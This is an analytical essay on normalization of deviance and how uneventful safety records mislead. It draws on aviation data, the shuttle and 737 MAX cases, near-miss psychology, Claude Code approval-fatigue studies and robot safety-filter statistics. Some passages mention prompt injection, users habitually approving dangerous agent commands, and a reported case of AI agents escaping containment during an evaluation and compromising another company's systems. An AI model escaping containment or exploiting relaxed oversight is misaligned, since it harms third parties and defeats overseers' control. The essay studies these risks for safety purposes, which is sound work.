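The NTSB found no figures on how often business pilots in general skip the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62 percent of these flights and no check before 2.03 percent. In total, 25,381 flights, or 17.66 percent,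 left without the full check.

News of the crash made little difference. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80 percent before the crash to 1.47 percent after it, but an unusually bad January 2013 had inflated the earlier figure. By the end of 2015, the share had risen to 2.03 percent. Partial checks stayed about as common as before.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats the aircraft's design as a case of normalization. In this account, MCAS began as a minor system that would act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded the system's authority and made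 it depend on a single sensor, so one bad reading could set it off. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable.

The original standard and the accepted departures are easy to identify here, but the record of uneventful repetition is harder to find. Boeing made these changes before the airliner entered service, so no one could cite years of safe flights with the enlarged system. Barkett and colleagues point instead to decades of generally successful collaboration between Boeing and the FAA. Boeing employees, authorized to act for the FAA, did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw, and this history had led the agency to trust them instead of checking independently. Past success could plausibly weaken a safeguard in this way, but the FAA had become confident in a company, whereas NASA's engineers had become used to a particular kind of damage.

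Barkett and colleagues' account of Boeing is also in tension with their definition of normalization of deviance, which they contrast with the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who knowingly trades safety for profit. They write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. The more the people in charge understood the danger, the less the case resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, where managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

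The 737 MAX is therefore a debatable example of normalization of deviance but a clearer example of design drift, which makes it especially relevant to software. O-ring erosion left damaged rubber that engineers could measure after each flight, but a program that is given more authority from one version to the next leaves no physical damage to measure. To notice the change, somebody has to compare the new version with the original purpose as well as with the previous version.

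### What a review of 33 papers found

In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on the subject in high-risk industries. They searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33. Fourteen of these concern healthcare, and most of the others come from oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, rail and firefighting. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters.

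The review grouped the papers' findings into seven themes: growing used to risk, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the response to early warnings. The model based on these themes describes a cycle, much like the one Vaughan found at NASA, that continues until an accident happens or someone acts on a near miss. Emphasis varied by industry. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three of those papers covered growing used to risk, compared with eight of the nine from energy and process industries.

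Most of the examples involve front-line staff. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the end of a procedure to free the operating room sooner. In a rail study by Naweed and colleagues, with 28 participants, drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster. On some journeys, they routinely drove from one caution signal to the next without seeing a clear signal.

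Two of the papers come closer to describing how people in charge loosen safety limits. Creedy observes that when a departure from a standard causes no visible harm, people may conclude that the standard was too conservative. Heimann describes organizations that begin by guarding against dangerous mistakes and have few accidents as a result. Managers then turn their attention to precautions that seem to waste time and money, and they keep cutting until something fails. Heimann's account of how a safety rule's success can weaken support for it is still a theory.

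Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of much of the field. They call the literature mostly conceptual and report that 21 of the studies relied on secondary data and several of the others were case studies. They did not grade the studies for quality, because the usual tools assess data that conceptual papers do not have. A single researcher coded the texts, and nobody has yet tested the model.

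The review's search method is another reason for caution. The team looked for papers containing phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". Researchers who use these phrases have usually decided that the idea fits their case, and a study of a company that kept its standards would have had little reason to include them. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined, but it is better evidence that writers in all these sectors have found the concept useful.

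### The problem with starting from accidents

Suppose that 1,000 organizations operate dangerous equipment, and that 900 of them gradually loosen their limits while the other 100 keep theirs fixed. If one percent of each group has a disaster, investigators will find gradual loosening in nine of the ten disasters. Loosening will look like the cause, although in this example it made no difference. To learn whether it raises the risk, researchers would also have to count the organizations that loosened their limits and came to no harm, which commissions of inquiry do not investigate. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own cases, which they chose because the records were unusually full. They write that such cases show how the process works but cannot show how often it ends in failure.

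Hindsight also affects how investigators read the history of a single organization. NASA's engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, including foam loss. Someone who knows that foam destroyed Columbia can pick out the decisions about foam, ignore the other anomalies, and find a series of decisions that leads straight to the accident. The engineers faced those decisions one at a time. The same method would produce an equally neat series for problems that never killed anyone, such as the cracked turbine blades that Feynman described.

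An accident can fit more than one theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the kind of failure that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. Barkett and colleagues attribute the same accident to years of improvised workarounds that had become normal practice, and they call the two explanations complementary. They may be, but if almost any accident can be read as normalization of deviance, further accidents will do little to test the idea.

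The hindsight objection has limits. NASA had written down the no-debris rule, the 1983 anomaly and the "in-family" classifications before Columbia's last flight, so hindsight did not create the departures or the decisions to accept them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board knew the risk of hindsight and tried to reconstruct how each incident had looked to the people who reviewed it. The case studies are good evidence that organizations accept departures in this way and that a formal review can approve each step, but poor evidence of how common the process is or how much danger it usually adds.

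Recorded data from ordinary operations can fill part of that gap. NBAA selected flights because the aircraft had recorders, regardless of how the flights ended. The recordings showed whether the rudder had moved from stop to stop, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a crew had been careless. Crews skipped all or part of the check on more than one flight in six, although the Bedford pilots did so far more often than most. Accidents of the Bedford type are rare, so nearly all of the 25,381 flights without a full check must have ended safely. An investigator who saw only Bedford might wrongly conclude that skipping the check usually leads to disaster, or that these two pilots were unlike everyone else.

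The count provides less evidence about whether standards slip over time. The monthly rate of noncompliance varied between about 13 and 22 percent over the three years with no lasting rise, so the group as a whole was not drifting. Individual crews may have been, if others improved enough to keep the average level. The sample also probably understates noncompliance across the industry. Only about one percent of business aircraft operators had a program for monitoring flight data, and those that choose to monitor themselves are likely to be more careful than the rest.

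Records from ordinary operations can also have more than one explanation. Dillon and colleagues, as described by Sedlar and colleagues, charted the anomalies that NASA reported over the life of the shuttle and found that the number fell as missions accumulated before each of the two disasters. They attribute the fall to people no longer regarding familiar problems as anomalies. That may well be right, but the number could also have fallen because engineers fixed problems and the maturing vehicle produced fewer new ones. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent count of what went wrong on each flight.

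A stronger study would follow many operators for years, log every change to their safety limits, and compare accident rates between operators that loosened their limits and those that did not. None of the 33 studies in the review does this. Serious accidents are so rare that such a study would need very many operators, which may be why nobody has done it.

### Are AI developers drifting now?

The idea has also been applied to companies that have not yet had a disaster, where there is no hindsight to draw on and much less evidence. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, relays an argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger is mainly concerned with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read. He says that companies let AI models take consequential actions based on unreliable output, find that this usually goes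 well, and over time relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they wrongly conclude from the lack of a successful attack that their security is robust.

The argument is especially strong where there are attackers. Unlike cold weather at a launch, an attacker can wait until a system is worth attacking, so a year without attacks may only mean that nobody has tried. But this is still an argument about how companies are likely to behave, and we would need a record of the oversight they have dropped to know how many of them behave that way.

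Barkett and colleagues argue at greater length that AI developers are prone to drift, through four mechanisms. One is production pressure, which comes from competition among a handful of companies and between the United States and China. It makes safety work look like an obstacle and puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution, as happened to Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch. Another is false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no catastrophe, developers take this as support for both the model and the evaluations, and stricter standards become harder to argue for. Barkett and colleagues counter that assurance with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

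Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, here means the separation of safety researchers, product teams and executives, which can keep a worrying result from reaching the people who decide whether to release a model, or from influencing their decision. The evidence offered is mainly public statements by safety researchers who left their companies. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI developers write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them, and most of the expertise needed to evaluate the newest models is inside the same companies. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft.

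These mechanisms are easier to find than drift itself. Almost any company with competitors, past successes and more than one department has the first three to some degree, including companies that never hurt anyone. The fourth is more distinctive, but "erosion" is an odd word for it, since the same paper describes AI governance as still embryonic. Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had a specification that allowed no debris, but Barkett and colleagues observe that in a field without mature standards, whatever the industry already does becomes the baseline.

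The safety policies that AI developers publish offer the best substitute. They set out in advance what a company says it will do and are revised by people with the authority to do so, so they resemble NASA's waivers more closely than the Bedford pilots' habits do. But a weaker policy does not prove that a company is drifting; as Barkett and colleagues concede, "consistency is not proof". The resignations and policy revisions fit normalization, but they also fit organizations that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues add that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was, but doubt that awareness is enough while the organizational structures stay the same.

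To tell the two explanations apart, they propose collecting successive versions of the companies' safety policies, coding each change as stricter or more permissive, and comparing the changes with a timeline of safety incidents and competitive events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds stronger or better specified, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events and make the language more permissive. The revision histories are already public, so researchers could start now. They would need to allow for coincidence, because competitors release models so often that many revisions will fall close to a release whatever their cause.

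A harder problem is that the test could misclassify the case that gave the process its name. NASA accepted O-ring erosion in 1984 in response to new safety information, Thiokol's calculation and laboratory test, so a researcher using this method would probably code the decision as learning. The same would happen if an AI developer relaxed a rule because a year of evaluations had found nothing wrong. But the developer would have learned something only if the evaluations could have detected the problem.

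## Why does an uneventful record persuade people to accept less margin?

A safe flight or a clean evaluation tends to reassure people even when it could not have revealed the danger. Part of the reason is how individuals judge risk, which psychologists can study in experiments that don't put budgets or careers at stake. In organizations, cost and workload pressures can also lead people to accept less margin, even if everyone involved understands the danger. These causes call for different remedies, because better information may correct a misjudgment but does not reduce the cost of a delay.

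### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or remaining margin. In principle, people can learn about a danger from a near miss without suffering the harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organizations seldom do so because they count near misses as successes. In their study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and both well above the one who had failed.

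In further experiments, participants directed a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through bad weather that might wreck it. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures, but in one experiment only one of the two groups also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing calculated risk from felt risk. Someone can believe the probability of failure is unchanged and still feel less threatened by it.

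A rover that has survived several storms could be sturdier than its designers thought, so a little extra confidence may be reasonable. But people go wrong when they treat survival as a correction to the original risk estimate. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), a conference talk on process safety, warns that a near miss can lead people to conclude falsely that the risk was overestimated from the start.

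The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this in three settings: a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants varied in their real experience with such hazards. Those who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more willing to protect themselves.

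The researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, but the same event can be seen as either. In an example on PreventionWeb, a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, and residents can take this as proof that the threat was exaggerated or that they were lucky. Similarly, an engineer reviewing a robot's log could describe the same event as "the arm stopped with 10 centimetres to spare" or "the arm came within 10 centimetres of her head". The experiments suggest that the second wording would make a colleague less willing to loosen the limit.

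These experiments involved hypothetical dangers and few decisions, so they show that a near miss can shift a choice but not that judgment erodes over years. Airline records provide some longer-term evidence. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. According to Georgetown University's account of the research, apparent success leads decision-makers to settle into existing routines and look less hard for improvements.

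NASA's records are harder to interpret. Sedlar and colleagues describe a fall in shuttle anomaly reports, which could reflect either normalization or repairs. A study of anomalies from uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 suggests that reporting can change independently of the hardware. According to the trade publication Design World, people recognized more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. A falling count is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is getting safer, although it does not prove that the vehicle is getting less safe.

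### Why experience hides rare events

Even without a near miss, people who learn about a risk from experience can underestimate it. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. The second group pressed two buttons on a screen as often as they liked, saw an outcome each time, and then chose one button to play for real.

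In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most people who read the odds took the certain loss, while most of those who had sampled outcomes took the gamble.

Small samples explain much of the difference. Participants typically pressed each button seven or eight times, for a total of about 15 presses. The risky button had a 10 percent chance of producing the large loss on each press, so about 48 percent of people who pressed it seven times would never have seen that loss. For an event with a 1 percent chance, about 60 percent of people would not see it in 50 tries. Hertwig and colleagues also found that recent outcomes influenced people more than early ones, so someone who had seen the loss could still discount it after a run of good outcomes.

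Psychologists disagree about how much of people's tendency to discount rare events comes from small samples. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that people weigh what they have seen in the usual way but have seen too little. If so, a company with a large fleet could reduce the problem by pooling the experience of all its robots. But pooling helps less if people also discount rare events that are in the data. In the rover experiment, near-miss information made participants bolder even though they had the failure data in front of them, so supplying the numbers may not be enough.

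### When most alarms are false

Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were genuine. This works badly if people cannot tell which alarms are genuine, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will miss about three-quarters of the real emergencies.

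The effect is not inevitable. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined records of collision alerts, many of them false, from US air traffic control centres and found little sign that controllers had stopped responding. A likely reason is that controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and judge each alert for themselves. People are more likely to ignore an alarm when they have no way to check it.

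A robot's safety filter brakes as readily on its thousandth false alarm as on its first, but the people who review its interventions and set its limits may lose patience. They often cannot check whether a particular stop was needed, and even one that was needed may not impress them. AIHA, an American association of occupational health professionals, observes in *Interpreting near misses* that until something bad happens, most people see near misses as false alarms.

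### How cost and workload push practice toward danger

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how margins can shrink without anyone badly misjudging the risk in their own work. His model represents each possible way of doing a job as a point in a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and crossing the third can cause an accident.

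People vary how they work because conditions change. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. By itself, it would not move practice in any particular direction. But staff learn which variations save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. These pressures push practice away from overwork and bankruptcy, and so toward the boundary where accidents happen. Staff can feel exhaustion coming and accountants can forecast a loss, but there may be no warning that work is nearing the limit of safe operation until someone crosses it.

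Backup protection makes it harder to see how close a system is to an accident. If a system has several defences, weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. How far one department can safely loosen its limits also depends on what other departments have already changed. Suppose a robot maker's software team lets an arm get closer to people before it stops, because the arm has a strict force limit, while the hardware team raises the force limit because the arm stops so far from people. Each team's reasoning would be sound if the other team had left its limit unchanged.

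Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure and the ship's transfer to a port that required a different docking procedure. The people whose decisions led to these conditions worked in different places, each trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them was well placed to see how the decisions combined.

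Rasmussen thought larger margins might not solve the problem, because people adapt to them. He cited ships' radar and anti-lock brakes, which can lead users to go faster. A safety campaign counters this tendency, but only while it continues. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He thought operating close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a large margin that would shrink unpredictably. This reasoning supports some loosening, but only if someone has located the boundary first.

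Starbuck and Milliken's *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988) shows that competent organizations can reduce safety margins deliberately. Engineers build in reserves, and managers are expected to find waste. After enough successes, a reserve looks like waste, so the organization trims it, sees no harm, and trims again. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning. Much of it is good management, and it is how most technologies become affordable. But an organization that judges each cut only by whether something goes wrong won't learn that it has cut too far until something breaks.

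They also distinguish three beliefs about how a success affects the odds of the next one: it might leave them unchanged, raise them because people have learned, or lower them because people have grown careless. An organization that believes success makes further success more likely will cut its reserves because of a good record, and the cuts can make the belief false. After Challenger, a manager responsible for the boosters described the launch as "taking essentially the same risk" that NASA had taken since it first saw erosion. This description treats the risk as a constant that previous flights had shown to be tolerable.

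In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Dekker adds that the bodies meant to prevent drift can contribute to it. His best-known case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after a screw that moved the horizontal tail failed for lack of grease. The airline lubricated the part about every 700 flight hours in 1985 but, after several extensions, only about every 2,550 hours by 1996. Each extension was a modest increase over the previous interval, and regulators accepted the longer schedules. The FAA was supposed to provide an independent check, but it relied on much the same evidence as the airline, including a record of aircraft that had not crashed.

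### What would count against these explanations?

The psychological and organizational accounts lead to different predictions. If misjudgment is the main cause, people should loosen limits after near misses even when they gain nothing by it, and should do so more slowly when those events are described as almost-disasters. If pressure to save time and money is the main cause, the description should make little difference. Companies would be expected to loosen the limits that slow their work the most, even if other limits offer less protection, and to do so faster when competition increases.

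It would count against both explanations if a group of companies under heavy commercial pressure kept expensive limits unchanged for many years without an accident or a regulator to remind them of the risk. It would also count against both if companies loosened limits only after tests that could have revealed harm, and tightened them about as often when the tests went badly, because that would look like ordinary engineering.

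The existing evidence does not fit a steady drift away from safe practice. Business pilots skipped control checks at roughly the same rate throughout the three years of NBAA's data, although skipping saves effort and almost never has consequences. The pilots may have already settled at a point where the pressures in Rasmussen's model balanced, but if the model fits both a rising rate and a flat one, it explains little. To test it properly, researchers would have to identify the pressures and the safety boundary in advance and then predict which limits will move. Rasmussen claimed only that migration is "very likely", so a few stable companies would not refute him.

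### How people supervise AI agents

AI coding agents provide unusually detailed data on people who may loosen a precaution whenever they choose. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

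Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

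The rise in automatic approval is consistent with complacency. After a user approves hundreds of harmless commands, the precaution starts to seem pointless. Anthropic favours a different explanation, that experienced users stop checking every step in advance and instead watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong. Within the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It can therefore be sensible to intervene less as the tool improves.

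The interruption figures are only limited evidence of better supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly problems with getting the work done, and the listed reasons do not include stopping a dangerous command. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer newcomers toward manual approval. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions.

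Researchers need to know how many dangerous actions users miss to choose between the explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was observing. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

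The decline is consistent with complacency, but it explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than ordinary users. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

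Ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. Users may guard well against some dangers and poorly against others. An experienced user who watches the agent can catch a mistake that slowly spoils the work. A single destructive command in a long series of safe ones gives less warning, and a user who approves out of habit is unlikely to stop it.

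Because the vendor planted the dangerous commands in the experiment, it knew exactly how many there were and could count the misses, which usage logs do not allow. A user who has approved 1,000 requests without trouble does not know whether any of them was dangerous.

### The cost of a stop and the value of a catch

A company that runs robots with safety filters is in much the same position as that user, except that the cost of its precaution appears in the accounts. If 200 warehouse robots each make ten needless 15-second stops a day, the fleet loses more than eight hours of work daily. A manager can chart that figure, compare it with last month's and ask an engineer to reduce it.

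Now suppose that one stop in 50,000 prevents an injury. The fleet stops 730,000 times a year, so the filter prevents about 15 injuries a year. The log records those stops as 15 more brief delays, and the people who would have been hurt finish their shifts without knowing it. AIHA compares the way such precautions look to snapping your fingers to keep elephants away when there are no elephants. The filter can look just as pointless because nobody sees the injuries it prevents.

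If an engineer loosens a limit and halves the number of stops, the company saves about four hours on the first day. If the change also removes half of the stops that prevent injuries, about seven more people will be injured each year, and the first of these injuries will come after about seven weeks on average. By then, the company will have saved more than 200 hours, and the engineer may already have used the uneventful weeks to justify loosening the limit again.

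## How much safety can an uneventful record prove?

An engineer who loosens a limit and then sees a month without incidents has learned something about safety, but usually much less than it seems. How much depends on how many times the safety filter had to prevent harm that month, and the number of hours the robots worked can be a poor guide to that.

### The rule of three

Suppose a filter has faced n demands and prevented harm every time. If the demands are independent and the filter fails each with probability p, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor filter will occasionally have a perfect run by luck, so statisticians ask how large p could be before that luck became implausible. By convention, they use a threshold of 5 percent, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small,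 the largest plausible p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients cannot rule out a death rate of 3 percent.

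The shortcut works for more than about 30 trials, and with fewer, one has to solve the original equation. A filter that has made five real catches out of five could still have a failure probability as high as 45 percent, because a filter that bad would catch five in a row about one time in 20. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 demands without a failure.

The 45 percent figure is an upper bound on the failure rate of a filter with five catches, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that multiplying two 95 percent bounds produces a result more pessimistic than a 95 percent bound.

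Even so, the bound can show how little a record supports a safety claim. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. By the same calculation, those flights were consistent with a risk of up to 12 percent per launch. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. The flight record was compatible with that figure, but also with a risk more than 10,000 times as high.

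### Quiet hours and rare demands

The rate at which a filtered robot causes harm is the product of two numbers:

rate of harm = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The injury rate depends on how often a robot's safety filter is needed, multiplied by the probability that the filter fails when needed. Loosening the filter's limits raises that probability. Hours without an injury put a bound only on the product, which may be small simply because the filter is rarely needed. Similarly, ten years without a fire in a house is fair evidence that fires there are rare, but hardly any evidence that the smoke alarm works.

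Suppose a company's robots face one demand per million robot-hours. A site with ten robots working ten hours a day accumulates 100 robot-hours a day, so it would face a demand about once every 27 years. If somebody disconnected the filters there, the site would still have a 96 percent chance of getting through the next year without an injury. Its manager could truthfully report years of safe operation without knowing whether the filters work.

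If the company has 10,000 such robots, a demand occurs somewhere in the fleet about every ten days. The filters intervene twice an hour on each robot, so only about one intervention in two million responds to a real demand.

Now an engineer loosens a limit across the fleet, which raises the probability of failure on demand from 1 percent to 10 percent without anyone knowing. She runs a 30-day trial, during which the expected number of demands is three.

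| Probability of failure on demand | Average time between injuries | Chance of 30 days without an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (original limit) | 1,000 days | 97 percent |
| 10 percent (loosened limit) | 100 days | 74 percent |
| 100 percent (no working filter) | 10 days | 5 percent |

The loosened filter has made injuries ten times as frequent, yet it passes the trial about three times out of four. Three million robot-hours without an injury are barely enough to rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, that the filters do nothing. If the engineer initially thought the change was equally likely to be harmless or to have this tenfold effect, a month without injuries should raise her confidence that it was harmless from 50 percent to 57 percent.

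A longer trial would help, but it would have to last 300 days to have a 95 percent chance of producing an injury under the loosened limit, and the danger would become clear only if someone were hurt. One injury would not prove that the loosened limit was more dangerous, because the original limit had a 26 percent chance of producing at least one in the same period.

The company could instead count demands and check that the filters handled each one. Collecting 300 would take a little over eight years, and the engineers would have to pick them out of about 600 million interventions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) suggests that assessors who are unsure what kinds of failure occurred should calculate their confidence under every possible classification and use the lowest result. By the same principle, a company that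 thinks between 30 and 300 of its logged stops were demands should count only 30, which gives a bound of about 10 percent.

### How far testing can go

Eight years is short by the standards of aviation, where the usual requirement for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in any given system, and an aircraft has many systems.

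They asked what a person with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. The imaginary fleet, which works 36.5 million robot-hours a year, would need 27 years to build that record.

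Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such equipment would rarely allow more than ten copies. A company with 10,000 robots at work can gather evidence much faster than that, but it still can't verify such a low failure rate within the life of a product.

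Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that show up often are removed first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a program that researchers had debugged six times. They estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

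Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on how dependable anyone can claim software to be varies with the system and the evidence engineers can collect. They rejected the reading, sometimes given to the papers above, that this limit is fixed. For example, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but it was then uncertain whether the simulator was accurate and whether each result was correctly judged a pass or a failure.

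As a matter of policy, British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. This limit pushed designers towards separate backup protection. By the rule of three, engineers would need 30,000 demands without a failure to support even that figure. At one demand every ten days, the fleet would take about 820 years to reach that number, unless engineers staged the demands deliberately.

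### What can break the calculation

These fleet figures all assume that demands keep arriving at one per million robot-hours. The planner largely determines that rate, and a company can replace the planner overnight.

If a better planner makes dangerous commands ten times rarer, the filter's probability of failure on demand can rise tenfold without causing more injuries than before. This holds only while dangerous commands stay rare. Suppose a later update contains a flaw that makes them 100 times more common than they were before the planner improved, so that the fleet faces ten a day. There would be an injury about every ten days with the original limit and about one every day with the loosened limit. Loosening the limit would then add more than 300 injuries a year, compared with about one every three years before the flaw. A new task can have the same effect with no change to the software,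 if it brings the robots closer to people or puts something sharp in their grippers.

An attacker who takes control of the planner can create demands at will. If he sends ten harmful commands, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent when the filter fails on 1 percent of demands, and 65 percent when it fails on 10 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because he would look for commands that the filter handles badly.

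Faults common to every robot can also cause many demands at once. An average of one demand every ten days could mean several quiet years followed by an update that produces 1,000 demands in an afternoon. About ten would get past the original filter and about 100 past the loosened one, possibly before anybody could stop the fleet. Because the robots share design faults, 10,000 of them don't provide 10,000 independent tests, even though they meet different people in different aisles.

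The planner and the filter may also share a weakness. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Similarly, if a robot's planner and filter rely on the same camera, glare that hides a person from the planner may also hide her from the filter. The filter would then be least reliable in the situations where glare makes it necessary.

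A single average failure rate can hide differences between conditions. Suppose the filter fails on 0.5 percent of demands in good light and 20 percent in glare. It then fails on about 1.5 percent of all demands at a site where 5 percent occur in glare, but on about 10 percent at a site where half do. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for judging the performance of machine-learning components in automated driving, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

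Loosening a limit also makes the old record less relevant. An arm that begins braking 50 centimetres from a person and needs 30 to stop will still stop in time if the person leans in by 15 centimetres. If it begins braking at 40, the same lean results in contact. Three hundred catches at the old setting are therefore not equivalent to 300 at the new one, even though the filter's software and hardware are otherwise identical.

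### Carrying old evidence forward

Discarding all earlier evidence after every change would waste a lot of knowledge. Bayesian statistics can keep some of it by combining a prior belief about the failure rate with results from tests or service. The danger is that the conclusion may depend mostly on the prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, they essentially have to believe it before testing begins.

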